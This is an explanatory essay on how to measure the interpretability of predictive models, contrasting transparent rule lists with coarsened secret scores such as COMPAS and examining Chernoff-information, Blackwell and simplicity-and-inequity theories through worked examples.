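# Measuring the interpretability of predictive models, and telling transparency apart from coarse outputs

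## What makes a predictive model interpretable, and how is that tested?

A predictive model is a rule, usually learned by a computer from data, that turns the recorded features of a case into a predicted class, probability or score. In a criminal court, the case is a defendant, the features are facts such as age, sex and number of earlier offences, and the output is a forecast of whether the police will arrest that person again. Lenders use such models to decide on loans, and hospitals use them in diagnosis. Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how a model reaches its predictions. Transparency is the narrower concept of how well a given person can see and follow the model's internals, which are the rules, weights or steps between input and output.

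Not every model needs to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that software that sorts letters by postal code can run without explanations, because people have studied the problem well and trust the results. In their account, interpretability is needed when people want something besides a prediction that they cannot fully specify. For example, a bank may want its loan model to be fair but have no complete list of the ways it could be unfair. Lipton (2016) makes a similar argument about measurement in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The usual performance metrics need only the model's predictions and the true outcomes, so if people still ask for interpretability once they have those metrics, they must want something that predictions alone do not supply. That is a reason to be wary of any measure of interpretability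 based only on outputs.

### A short rule list and a secret score

A decision list, or rule list, is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case fixes its output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that forecasts arrest within two years. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest.
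2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old woman with two prior offences fails the first condition and meets the second, so the list predicts an arrest. With only one prior offence, she would meet none of the conditions, and the last line would apply. A reader can check this by hand and see that the list leaves out factors such as the seriousness of the current charge.

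The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a computer found it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe the algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). It looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, a further rule stays in only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is far too large to try them all, so the algorithm calculates, for each unfinished list, the best value that any extension of it could reach. If that is worse than the best list found so far, the algorithm drops the unfinished list and all its extensions. When nothing remains to examine, the result comes with a proof that no other list of the candidate rules does better on the training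 data.

Those data came from Broward County, Florida, where courts already had another predictor, Northpointe's commercial product COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Rudin says the calculation uses more than 130 factors. The formula is a trade secret, which makes COMPAS a black-box score, meaning a numerical prediction whose calculation is secret or too complicated for its user to follow.

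The step from ten scores to three labels is an example of coarsening, which means replacing a fine-grained output with one of a few levels. ProPublica's reporters fitted a statistical model of the time until a new offence, once with the ten scores and once with the three labels. The concordance, which is the share of pairs of defendants whose risk the predictor ranks in the right order, was 66.4 percent with ten scores and 63.6 percent with three labels. For another part of the analysis, the reporters merged medium and high, which left two levels. Their counts for that version imply a correct forecast for 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or about 65 percent. Coarsening discarded some information about risk, and a defendant given one of two or three levels learns no more about how the questionnaire answers led to it than a defendant given one of ten scores.

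Angelino and colleagues found the list and COMPAS about equally accurate on the Broward County data, and Rudin reports that they have similar rates of both kinds of error. They differ in whether people can see how they work, and this has practical consequences. The list ignores the seriousness of the current crime, as anyone who reads it can see. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and she suspects that many judges do not know this.

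The list and COMPAS differ in more than transparency. The list uses three features and COMPAS uses more than 130, and an algorithm produced the list, while experts designed COMPAS by hand. If judges reacted differently to the two, transparency would be only one possible reason. An experiment on users has to hold the predictions fixed and vary only what people can see.

Rudin uses "black box" for both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that their owners keep secret, and places COMPAS in the second group. Its documentation suggests that it would be an interpretable model if Northpointe published it, and publication would make it more transparent without changing its predictions. An outsider can at least see which variables a complicated public model uses and what form the function takes, but may not even be able to run test cases through a simple secret one.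 A company that wants to keep its model secret also has a reason to make it complex, since competitors could easily reconstruct a very simple formula from its outputs.

### Few outputs, with and without transparency

Short rule lists have few distinct outputs. Angelino and colleagues define a rule list as a number of rules followed by a default rule that catches every remaining case. Each case gets its output from the first rule whose condition it meets, or from the default if it meets none. All cases handled by the same rule get the same output, so a list with m rules before the default has at most m + 1 distinct outputs.

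The re-arrest list has three rules and a default, so it could have four outputs, but it has only two because all three rules predict an arrest. It could reach four if each rule gave its own probability, as in a variant called a falling rule list, where the probabilities decrease from top to bottom. The argument also covers decision trees, since every tree can be rewritten as a list.

A rule list with n distinct outputs needs at least n − 1 rules, so reproducing the ten COMPAS scores would take at least nine rules, and reproducing the three labels at least two. These are only minimums. A score with three labels might behave exactly like a list of two rules, or it might take thousands of rules to match. A small number of outputs is therefore no evidence that a model is equivalent to a short list, even though every short list has few outputs.

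Transparent models do not have to be coarse either. In a scoring system, the user adds up points for each feature. Rudin's *Scoring Systems* reproduces an eight-item scale from the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing. It gives one point for being male, three for being under 24, two for living in Philadelphia and one for a single prior arrest, so someone who meets all four criteria has seven points before the other items are counted. Totals run from 0 to 14, which gives fifteen possible outputs, and a reader can follow every step of the calculation. Another example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a twelve-item form whose totals range from −24 to 32. Anyone can read how this score is calculated, and the guide also coarsens it by sorting totals into low (up to −8), medium (−7 to 13) and high (14 and above).

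| Model, and what it reports | Can an outsider follow the calculation? | Output levels |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rule list, arrest or no arrest | Yes | 2 |
| Pennsylvania scale, total points | Yes | 15 |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, risk category | Yes | 3 |
| COMPAS, score from 1 to 10 | No | 10 |
| COMPAS, risk label | No | 3 |

A judge who saw only the word "medium" could not tell whether it came from the published form or the secret formula. In *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (2018), Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues modelled interpretability in terms of output levels and conceded that their theory could not distinguish such cases either.

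### The whole model, its parts and its training

Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency, which apply to the model as a whole, its components and its training procedure.

Lipton calls transparency of the whole model simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, but human capacity is limited enough to rule out many models. The type of model doesn't determine its transparency, since an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The case for the re-arrest list therefore depends on its having only three rules. Simulatability can be judged by the size of the whole model or by the work needed for one prediction. Rudin gives the extreme example of a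 loan model with hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal. Hardly anyone could hold the whole model in mind, but a refused applicant needs to hear only one ground that applies, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of overdue accounts.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This excludes models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, even if those features are few. It may also count against part of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, because one of the twelve items is the total score from a separate instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist, and can contribute as many as 12 points. Lipton warns against taking intuitive parts at face value. The weight that a linear model gives to vaccination in predicting flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or weak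 immunity. A user who read the weight as a fact about vaccines would therefore misunderstand it, even though the weight is visible.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. In 2016, Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. CORELS does well by this criterion because it provides a certificate of optimality. The criterion hardly applies to COMPAS, which is not the product of any standard learning algorithm.

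Coarsening a black-box score does not make it more interpretable in any of these senses. It only adds a comparison with the cut-off points after the original calculation, so someone who could not follow that calculation still cannot. Lipton's definitions therefore treat coarsening correctly, but they do not provide a way to test whether a particular person can step through a particular model.

Rudin doubts that one definition of interpretability could serve every field, and describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained in ways that depend on the domain. For tables of meaningful features, the constraint is often sparsity, or a small number of terms, on the grounds that people can handle only about seven items at once. Elsewhere it may be additivity, a law of physics, or monotonicity, meaning that the prediction never falls as a certain feature rises. Sparsity in individual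 pixels makes no sense for images, so Rudin suggests networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training examples. The models range from those in which a person can see how all the variables act together to those with only a light constraint.

The definition lets each domain supply its own constraint, and only some constraints separate a transparent rule list from a coarse score. A limit on the number of rules applies to the model's internals, but monotonicity concerns only how outputs respond to inputs, so a secret score can satisfy it. If such a score never falls as prior offences increase, its low, medium and high labels never fall either. A court that used monotonicity as its only test of interpretability could therefore approve a formula that nobody outside the company had read.

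Lipton and Rudin distinguish transparency from explanations added afterwards, often by fitting a simpler substitute model to the outputs of a black box. The common test of a substitute is fidelity, how often it gives the same output as the original. Rudin objects that a substitute can agree with the original almost everywhere and still use quite different features. The example is ProPublica's analysis, which fitted a model of COMPAS scores with race among its variables and found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjustment for age, sex, criminal history and later offending. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that the COMPAS formula may not use race beyond those correlations. The disparity in the scores is real on either view, but it does not show how the formula works, because different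 internals can produce much the same pattern of outputs.

### Interpretable to whom?

The definitions so far mention "a person" without saying which one. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that this should be specified. It defines transparency as the level to which a system provides information about its internal workings and training data, and interpretability as the level to which someone gains that information, along with any explanations, and can use it. On these definitions, two people can receive the same information about a system and find it interpretable to different degrees.

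Tomsett and colleagues list six roles people can have around a model and apply them to bail decisions. The software company creates the system. The judge operates it and makes the decision. The defendant is subject to the decision and may want to contest it, for example on grounds of discrimination. Earlier defendants supplied the training data. On appeal, the defendant's lawyers become examiners of the original decision. They expect transparency to matter little to a decision-maker who does not operate the system, but to be the only thing that matters to the people in the training data, who never see an output.

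Under this scheme, it is hard to give a single verdict on COMPAS because the answer depends on who uses the score. Northpointe's staff can presumably follow the formula, so the score is transparent to them. A busy judge may find the label "high" quick to read and want nothing more. A lawyer who suspects a mistake needs the calculation, because neither the 1-to-10 score nor its three labels would help find the error. Rudin's slides describe one such mistake, in which a parole board turned down a prisoner, Glenn Rodriguez, because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all 130-entry questionnaires will contain an error.

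How interpretable a model is depends on the user's task as well as their role. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that someone at a hospital bedside has little time to digest an explanation, while a scientist may spend days on one. Experts may also prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one, so the smaller model can be the wrong choice for them.

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, draws the most sceptical conclusion, that interpretability is an opinion and nobody can compute it objectively, because it depends on how a person makes sense of a model and on that person's preferences. This argument is persuasive against any formula that gives a model a single score valid for everyone, but less persuasive against testing in general. Leblanc defines interpretability in terms of a person's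 capacity to understand the decision process from the model alone, and researchers can test that capacity by choosing a group of people and a task. They can then observe whether those people find an error or trace a prediction, whatever their opinion of the model. The result will hold for that group and task, but may not carry over to others.

### Tests with people, and tests without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide the available tests into three kinds, according to how much of the real situation they keep.

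An application-grounded test has real users do their real task with the model. To learn whether a model helps doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors diagnose with it and check whether they catch more errors or discover new facts. The fair baseline is how well explanations from other people help with the same task. For the re-arrest models, the test would give the rule list or the COMPAS score to judges who decide on bail. This evidence is the most direct and the most expensive, because experts' time is scarce.

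A human-grounded test still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several forms. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and work out the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They may also see an input and its output and say what must change for the model to give a different result. For example, the re-arrest list predicts arrest for a woman of 22 with two prior offences, and one fewer prior offence would remove that prediction.

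A functionally-grounded test involves no people. Researchers use a formal property, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree, as a proxy for interpretability and show that their model scores well on it. Such tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property goes with understanding. They also observe that proxies can be hard to compare. For example, a model that uses few features and a model that relies on a few typical examples are both sparse, and it is not obvious how to rank them. In 2017 they complained that much of the field relied on a "you'll know it when you see it" notion of interpretability.

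Nearly a decade later, there are more measures, but *Measuring Interpretability* (Goel and Weber, 2025), a systematic review of proposals to quantify interpretability in artificial intelligence, found no consensus on objective measurement. All the approaches measured aspects associated with interpretability, of which the review identifies four, rather than interpretability directly. The journal version, published under the same title in February 2026, reaches the same conclusion (Goel and Weber, 2026).

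*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) catalogues ways to evaluate explanations without human participants. The review covered 1,459 papers and kept 362 that proposed an original measure or a variant of one. These papers contained more than 400 measures, which the review merges into 41 groups. One group, which checks explanations against data sets with known correct answers, draws on 119 papers, while eight groups draw on only one paper each. Measures of explanation size come from 51 papers. Fidelity is the most common target, addressed directly by 18 groups, but there is no generally accepted way to quantify it. Few measures come with a threshold for what counts as a good explanation.

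That review covers explanations of black boxes and leaves out models that people can interpret directly, although many of the measures could apply to them. In one of the 41 groups, researchers run an explanation method on a transparent model whose workings they already know, and check whether the method recovers those workings. This tests the explanation method but assumes that the model is transparent.

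There are hundreds of measures and no common standard, so a measure's name is a poor guide to what it detects. One simple check, which needs no agreed definition of interpretability, is to apply a measure to a black-box score twice, first as it stands and then after cutting it into a few levels. The hidden calculation is the same, so a measure of transparency should give both versions the same rating. If the rating improves, the measure rewards coarse outputs, and if it worsens, the measure penalises them. For COMPAS, the check is whether "high" would be rated as more interpretable than "9".

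## Can a theory of human and machine decisions tell a transparent model from a coarse score?

Varshney and colleagues built their 2018 theory to answer the complaint that a model has to sacrifice accuracy to become interpretable. They argue that in high-stakes settings the model only advises and a person makes the final decision, so the accuracy that matters is that of the two together. Their mathematics comes from distributed detection, an engineering field that studies sensors which each observe part of a situation and can send only short messages. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, trace the field to military surveillance and describe the tandem network that the 2018 theory uses. In a tandem network, one sensor condenses its observation into a message, and the next combines that message with its own observation. In the 2018 theory, the first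 sensor represents the machine and the second represents the human.

### From likelihood ratios to messages

Each case belongs to one of two classes, such as people who will be arrested again (class 1) and people who will not (class 0). The machine observes some features of the case and the human observes others, which may be as vague as an impression in the courtroom. The theory assumes that the two observations are independent within each class.

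The machine computes a likelihood ratio, the probability of its observation in class 1 divided by the probability of the same observation in class 0. A ratio of 4 means the observation is four times as common in class 1 as in class 0. The machine then quantises the ratio by dividing the range of possible ratios into k bands, and sends only the number of the band that contains the ratio. The human works out the likelihood ratio of that message, multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of their own private observation, and chooses class 1 if the product is above a threshold. The threshold is 1 if the classes are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The human is an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how often each message and each private observation occurs in each class.

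Varshney and colleagues represent a black box with two bands because, they argue, it can transmit only its classification. They represent an interpretable model with more than two, reasoning that decision trees, rule sets and explanations added afterwards all divide cases into groups, much as bands do. They deny that each additional band makes a model more interpretable. They don't count a very large number of bands as interpretable, because people can process only so much information, but their equations include no such upper limit.

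The labels "black box" and "interpretable" fit the Broward County models badly. Under this theory, the re-arrest list is a black box because it reports only arrest or no arrest, while COMPAS is interpretable because it reports three levels. A defender of the theory could let the judge see which line of the list applied, which gives four levels. The list would then count as interpretable, but COMPAS would still be wrongly classed as interpretable too.

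### Chernoff information

To compare messages, the theory needs a measure of how differently they are distributed in the two classes. Let p(u) be the probability of message u in class 1 and q(u) its probability in class 0. Chernoff information is

C = the largest value of −log Σ p(u)^α q(u)^(1−α), for α between 0 and 1,

where the sum runs over all messages. As Nielsen (2022) explains in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, the sum measures the similarity of the two distributions. It equals 1 if they are identical, which makes C zero, and it shrinks as they overlap less. The exponent α sets the weight of each distribution, and the definition uses the α that separates them best.

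Herman Chernoff introduced the quantity C in 1952 to bound the probability of error. The smaller of two positive numbers is never larger than their weighted geometric mean, so with two equally common classes the best possible decision rule errs with probability at most ½e^(−C). With n independent observations of the same case, the error shrinks roughly like e^(−nC) when n is large, and *Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011) describes C as the best achievable exponent.

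The main theorem is that a human who has both the machine's message and a private observation has higher Chernoff information about the class when the machine has more levels. Varshney and colleagues infer that a network with two levels has a higher probability of error than one with more, and hence that interpretable models outperform black boxes.

### A worked example

Suppose the two classes are equally common and the machine's observation takes one of four values. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 1, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in class 0. The likelihood ratios of class 1 to class 0 are therefore 1/4, 2/3, 3/2 and 4. The human's impression is right 70 percent of the time, so its ratio is 7/3 when it favours class 1 and 3/7 when it favours class 0.

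If the machine sends all four values, the human chooses class 1 after a 4, even when their own impression favours class 0, because the product is 4 × 3/7, which is above 1. Likewise, the human always chooses class 0 after a 1. After a 2 or a 3, the human's impression is the stronger evidence and determines the decision. In class 1, the machine sends a misleading 1 with probability 0.1. It sends a 2 or a 3 with probability 0.5, and the human is then wrong 30 percent of the time. The total error rate is 0.1 + 0.15, or 25 percent, and by symmetry it is the same in class 0.

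Suppose the machine now sends only its best guess, which is class 0 for the values 1 and 2 and class 1 for 3 and 4. That guess is also right 70 percent of the time. When the machine and human disagree, the evidence balances exactly, so the human can do no better than a coin toss. The joint error is 30 percent, the same as for either alone.

A different two-level message works better than the machine's best guess, however. If the machine reports only whether the value is 1 or higher, the joint error falls to 27.5 percent. This message is a worse forecast, wrong in 35 percent of cases, but it identifies cases in which the human should abandon a first impression. Tsitsiklis warns in *Decentralized Detection* that the best messages may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". A better cut therefore provides half of the example's five-point gain without any extra levels.

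| What the machine reports | Levels | Chernoff information, machine and human together | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 or 3–4 (its best guess) | 2 | 0.174 | 30% |
| 1 or 2–4 | 2 | 0.155 | 27.5% |
| 1, 2–3 or 4 | 3 | 0.193 | 25% |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 4 | 0.204 | 25% |

### The same gain from a hidden score

The four values in the example could come from a decision list with three rules and a default, each with its own output, or from a secret formula with 130 inputs whose score the owner cuts into four bands. If both machines produce the four values with the same probabilities within each class, the human multiplies the same ratios and errs in 25 percent of cases with either one. The formula for C depends only on p(u) and q(u), not on how the machine produces u.

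Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction does not differentiate between a model that people can truly interpret and a black-box classifier with a quantised score, which they call "still uninterpretable". They think a fuller theory would have to capture this difference and other aspects of interpretability, such as the ability to examine errors specific to a feature and to deal with the effects of dataset shift, which is a difference between the training data and the cases a model is later used on.

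The theory rules out both problems because it assumes that the machine and the human know the true probabilities and that every observation is genuine. If a clerk types in the wrong number of prior offences, the human receives a band number that looks like any other. Transparency would matter only if the human received something besides u, such as the features that determined it, and also knew something about those features that the machine does not. Experiments are needed to find out whether real users can use such knowledge.

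The assumption of known probabilities also weakens the reply to the complaint that interpretability reduces accuracy. As Varshney and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption amounts to treating black boxes, explanations added afterwards and directly interpretable models as equally accurate, which need not be true of models trained on limited data.

The theory also fails a check that compares its ratings of a black-box score before and after the score is cut into bands. Reporting COMPAS as low, medium or high instead of 1 to 10 lowers the Chernoff information, as long as the merged scores carry different risks, so this measure penalises coarse outputs. Under the theory, merging medium and high, as ProPublica's reporters did, would change COMPAS from an interpretable model to a black box, even though its formula is secret in both cases.

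### Gaps in the proof

The proof begins by treating the joint Chernoff information as the sum of the Chernoff information in the message and in the human's private observation, which is not valid in general. At any fixed exponent, the logarithms add because the sum over pairs of independent signals is the product of the separate sums. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) uses this property for Rényi divergences, a family of measures with one member for each exponent. But Chernoff information uses the best exponent, and Nielsen proves that any two different distributions have exactly one. If the message and the private observation have different best exponents, the joint value must be smaller than the sum.

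The second row of the table is an example of this. The best exponent α is about 0.46 for the message and 0.5 for the human's impression. Their separate values, 0.0678 and 0.0872, add up to 0.1550, but the joint value is 0.1547. In the other three rows, symmetry makes 0.5 the best α for both, so the separate values add up exactly to the joint value.

The theorem survives because the addition is unnecessary. Consider a level with probability p₁ + p₂ in class 1 and q₁ + q₂ in class 0, and split it into two levels. For every α between 0 and 1,

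(p₁ + p₂)^α (q₁ + q₂)^(1−α) ≥ p₁^α q₁^(1−α) + p₂^α q₂^(1−α).

In the example, with α at ½, the merged level "2–3" contributes 0.5 to the sum, while 2 and 3 together contribute about 0.49 when the machine reports them separately. Splitting a level never increases the similarity of the two classes at any exponent. Multiplying by the human's sum at the same exponent preserves this inequality, so the joint similarity falls or stays the same at every α. Its smallest value therefore cannot rise, and the joint Chernoff information cannot fall. The information strictly increases if the two new levels have different likelihood ratios, which is always true of separate bands that both occur.

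Varshney and colleagues first describe an optimal quantiser, but their proof also assumes that the bands have equal width and that the larger number of levels is a multiple of the smaller. The bands are then nested, so every old threshold is also a new one. They say that other numbers of levels require only more bookkeeping, but this is wrong for bands of equal width. If a machine gives every case a probability of either 40 or 60 percent of belonging to class 1, two equal bands, with a cut at 50 percent, separate the cases perfectly. With three equal bands, the cuts are at 33 and 67 percent, so every case lands in the middle band and the message carries no information. A human whose own impression is right 55 percent of the time would err in 40 percent of cases with two bands and in 45 percent with three.

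So the finer message has to keep the old thresholds, or the machine has to use the best thresholds for each number of levels. With the best thresholds, more levels cannot hurt, since the machine could always keep its old thresholds and add one. Viswanathan and Varshney report that the best thresholds are generally hard to find. The COMPAS labels merge neighbouring scores, so every threshold between labels is also a threshold between two of the ten scores, and the first condition holds without a search.

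### Many observations and a single decision

The step from Chernoff information to error rates is even weaker. Chernoff's exponent describes how quickly error falls as independent observations of the same case accumulate, but a judge usually has one message about one defendant. For a single decision, C gives only an upper bound on the error rate, which can be far above the actual rate. For the message with four values, the bound is about 41 percent and the actual error is 25 percent.

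The table contains two exceptions to the rule that more Chernoff information means fewer errors. Moving from three levels to four raises C but leaves the error at 25 percent, because the human acts the same way after a 2 as after a 3. Replacing the machine's best guess with the report "1 or 2–4" lowers both C and the error.

Extra levels may give a better-informed human no advantage. If the human's impression is right 90 percent of the time, its likelihood ratio of 9 outweighs even the machine's strongest evidence. The human then ignores the machine and errs in 10 percent of cases, whether the message has two, three or four levels. This contradicts the claim that two levels always lead to more errors. Tsitsiklis allows for such cases and mentions sensors whose observations are so poor that the final decision-maker always disregards their messages.

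Mu and colleagues give an example in which a two-level signal beats a continuous one when there is only one observation, but not when there are many. The continuous signal is a number between 0 and 1. In one state of the world all numbers are equally likely, and in the other, higher numbers are more likely (the density at s is ½ + s). The two-level signal is a coin that is fair in the first state and comes up heads 63 percent of the time in the second. If both states are equally likely beforehand, someone guessing the state from one observation is right 56.5 percent of the time with the coin and 56.25 percent with the number. But a large enough sample of numbers is more useful for any decision than an equally large sample of coin tosses.

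### Blackwell's comparison of signals

For a single decision, then, the proof does not establish that more levels reduce error. A weaker claim follows from a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1951: an ideal reasoner never loses by receiving the finer of two nested messages. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains the theorem in terms of garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other's output alone, by adding noise or merging outputs. A score cut into bands is a garbling of the full score, made without noise. Anyone who receives the full score can cut it into the same bands and make the same decision they would have made with the bands alone, so the full score is at least as useful.

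This argument doesn't use exponents, and it holds for any class frequencies and any weighting of errors. It also doesn't require the machine's and the human's observations to be independent, because the human can ignore extra detail whether or not they are. Varshney and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that their conclusion holds without independence, and Viswanathan and Varshney describe finding optimal rules in that case as generally intractable.

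The converse, which is the harder half of Blackwell's theorem, is that a signal that is not a garbling of another is better than it for some decision. This is why the number of bands isn't enough to rank sets of bands with different thresholds. In the worked example, a person whose own impression is right 70 percent of the time makes 25 percent errors with the three-level report "1, 2–3 or 4" and 30 percent with the machine's best guess. A person with no impression does better with the best guess, making 30 percent errors instead of 35.

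The theorem covers coarsening a message, but not coarsening the facts the message describes. Rauh and colleagues construct a decision with three possible states of the world. The correct action has a payoff of 1 in two of the states, and every action has a payoff of 0 in the third. With a certain noisy signal, an agent's expected payoff is 3/8. If the third state is merged with one of the other two before the signal is generated, the expected payoff rises to 1/2. The original signal was good at detecting the third state, and merging the states shifts some of that precision to a state where the choice of action affects the payoff. Designing a predictive model around coarser categories of outcome may therefore produce a more useful signal, even though coarsening the output of a finished model cannot help an ideal reasoner.

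Real people are not ideal reasoners, and in some experiments they have done better with coarser signals. Blackwell's theorem allows for this, but it implies that any such benefit comes from the limits of the person reading the score, because the bands contain no information that was missing from the score. Like Chernoff information, the theorem does not measure transparency. A list and a secret formula are equivalent signals if they produce the same messages with the same probabilities.

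### Simplicity as merging

Varshney and colleagues count a model as interpretable when it reports more than a bare classification, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, connect interpretability with coarser outputs. They call a model simpler when it merges cases that a fuller model would tell apart. They regard simplification as one common way to make a model interpretable, but do not equate the two.

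In the theory, an institution such as a college or a lender ranks applicants and admits the top share r. Each applicant has yes-or-no features and belongs either to an advantaged group A or to a disadvantaged group D. A function f gives the applicant's true merit, such as the chance of repaying a loan, from the features alone, so two applicants with the same features have the same merit whatever their group. Group D's disadvantage is that the higher the merit of a combination of features, the more common that combination is in group A relative to group D.

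An approximate model divides the applicants into cells and assigns everyone in a cell the average merit of that cell. A cell is a cube if you can describe it by fixing some features and leaving the rest open. For example, "red cars" fixes two properties and leaves age and manufacturer open, but "things that are red or are cars" can't be described this way. A model is simple if all its cells are cubes and at least one of them merges applicants of different merit. Decision trees and models that drop some of the features have this form.

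Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a model by its efficiency, the average merit of the admitted applicants, and its equity, the share of admitted applicants who come from group D. One model strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures at every admission rate and better on both at some rate. They prove that every simple model can be strictly improved. They also prove that if a model ignores group membership and merges applicants of different merit, splitting its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity.

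The paper's worked example has two features. Applicants with both have a merit of 1, and everyone else has a merit close to 0. The paper leaves the frequencies as symbols, but numbers make the results easier to follow. Suppose there are two equally large groups, A and D. In group A, 90 percent of applicants have the first feature and 80 percent have the second. In group D, the shares are 10 and 20 percent. The features are independent within each group.

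A simple model that considers only the first feature puts half of all applicants into its upper cell. Their average merit is 0.74, and one in ten comes from group D. The improved model ranks the applicants from group D who have both features, 1 percent of the population, ahead of everyone else. If an institution admits 1 percent of applicants, this change raises the average merit of those admitted from 0.74 to 1, and the share from group D from a tenth to all of them. The change makes neither quantity worse at any admission rate.

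The same numbers illustrate the incentive to discriminate. Among applicants with the first feature, 80 percent of group A also have the second, but only 20 percent of group D do. An institution that cannot see the second feature can raise average merit by favouring group A. If it admits 45 percent of applicants on this basis, the share from group D drops from 10 percent to zero. An institution that saw both features would gain nothing from knowing the group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to a college that stops reading admission essays. Disadvantaged students with excellent essays can no longer show their skill, and the college gains a reason to judge their unread essays by their background.

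The full model is not necessarily fairer than the simple one. Ranking by true merit first admits everyone with both features, who make up 37 percent of the population. Fewer than 3 percent of this group come from group D, compared with 10 percent of those admitted under the simple model at the same admission rate. The model that beats the simple one on both counts does so by using group membership in favour of group D. The law may forbid this in some settings, although Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that group membership can also stand for something like geographic disadvantage, which institutions often consider. In some cases, though not in this example, a strict improvement also requires the institution to choose at random among applicants with identical features.

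The results also depend on the strong form of disadvantage. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which group A has the higher average merit (0.1816 against 0.174), but group D has the higher average both among applicants with the first feature and among those without it. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses within every subgroup. A simple model of this population cannot be strictly improved, and using group membership benefits group D.

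### Whether a banded score is simple

A band of a hidden score contains everyone whose total falls within a range, and such a set is rarely a cube. For example, a secret formula might give one point for each of three features and the label "high" for two points or more. Four combinations of features earn the label, and describing exactly those four requires an "or". The banded score is therefore not simple in this theory, whereas a decision tree with the same number of outputs is. The shape of the cells can thus distinguish models that have the same number of output levels.

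Whether a model is simple does not depend on whether anyone can see it. The three-point formula would still not be simple if its owner published it, although a child could then follow it. The Pennsylvania sentencing scale is not simple either, although it is public and works by adding points. A decision tree is simple even if a company keeps it secret.

The definition also excludes some transparent decision lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan mention short decision lists among the models they want to cover, and a list's cells are cubes if every rule tests a single feature. But the first rule of the re-arrest list tests both age and sex, to pick out men of 18 to 20. The third rule therefore covers people with more than three prior offences who are women or are over 20, and because of that "or" the cell is not a cube. By the strict definition, the three-rule list is no more simple than a typical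 banded score.

The theorems also cover some models that do not meet the definition of simplicity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the first result to what they call graded models. In every cell of a graded model, the feature combinations found in one group include all those found in the other. Any model that ignores group membership meets this condition, because it puts applicants with the same features in the same cell, whatever their group. A banded score that ignores group membership is therefore graded, whatever the shape of its bands. If it merges applicants of different merit, it can be strictly improved, and it creates the same incentive to use group membership.

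The theorems apply only if each band represents the true average merit of the people in it and the institution ranks the bands by those averages. A label such as "medium" meets this condition only if its users know how people with that label turn out on average. Publishing the formula would not change the bands or their averages, so a public score would lose as much efficiency and equity as a secret one. The theory does not cover a public formula that adds up weighted features and gives almost every applicant a different total, because such a formula need not group applicants together. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to that kind of simplification.

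## Do coarse scores help people decide without any transparency?

People often give a prediction too much or too little weight, and a coarser score can offset that error. An ideal reasoner, who doesn't make this error, never gains from a coarser score. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) develops a theory of when coarsening helps and tests it on loan specialists. In the experiment, the model behind the score stays the same and nobody sees how it works, so transparency cannot explain any improvement in decisions.

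### A decision-maker who misweighs the score

In the theory, a loan specialist forms an impression of an application, receives a message about a predictive model's score, and then approves or denies the loan. The bank chooses in advance how scores translate into messages and announces the rule, so the specialist isn't deceived. Both the bank and the specialist want to approve the loans that borrowers will repay. The bank judges decisions by Bayes' rule, the correct formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The specialist may depart from Bayes' rule in almost any way, as long as a higher score never makes them think repayment less likely.

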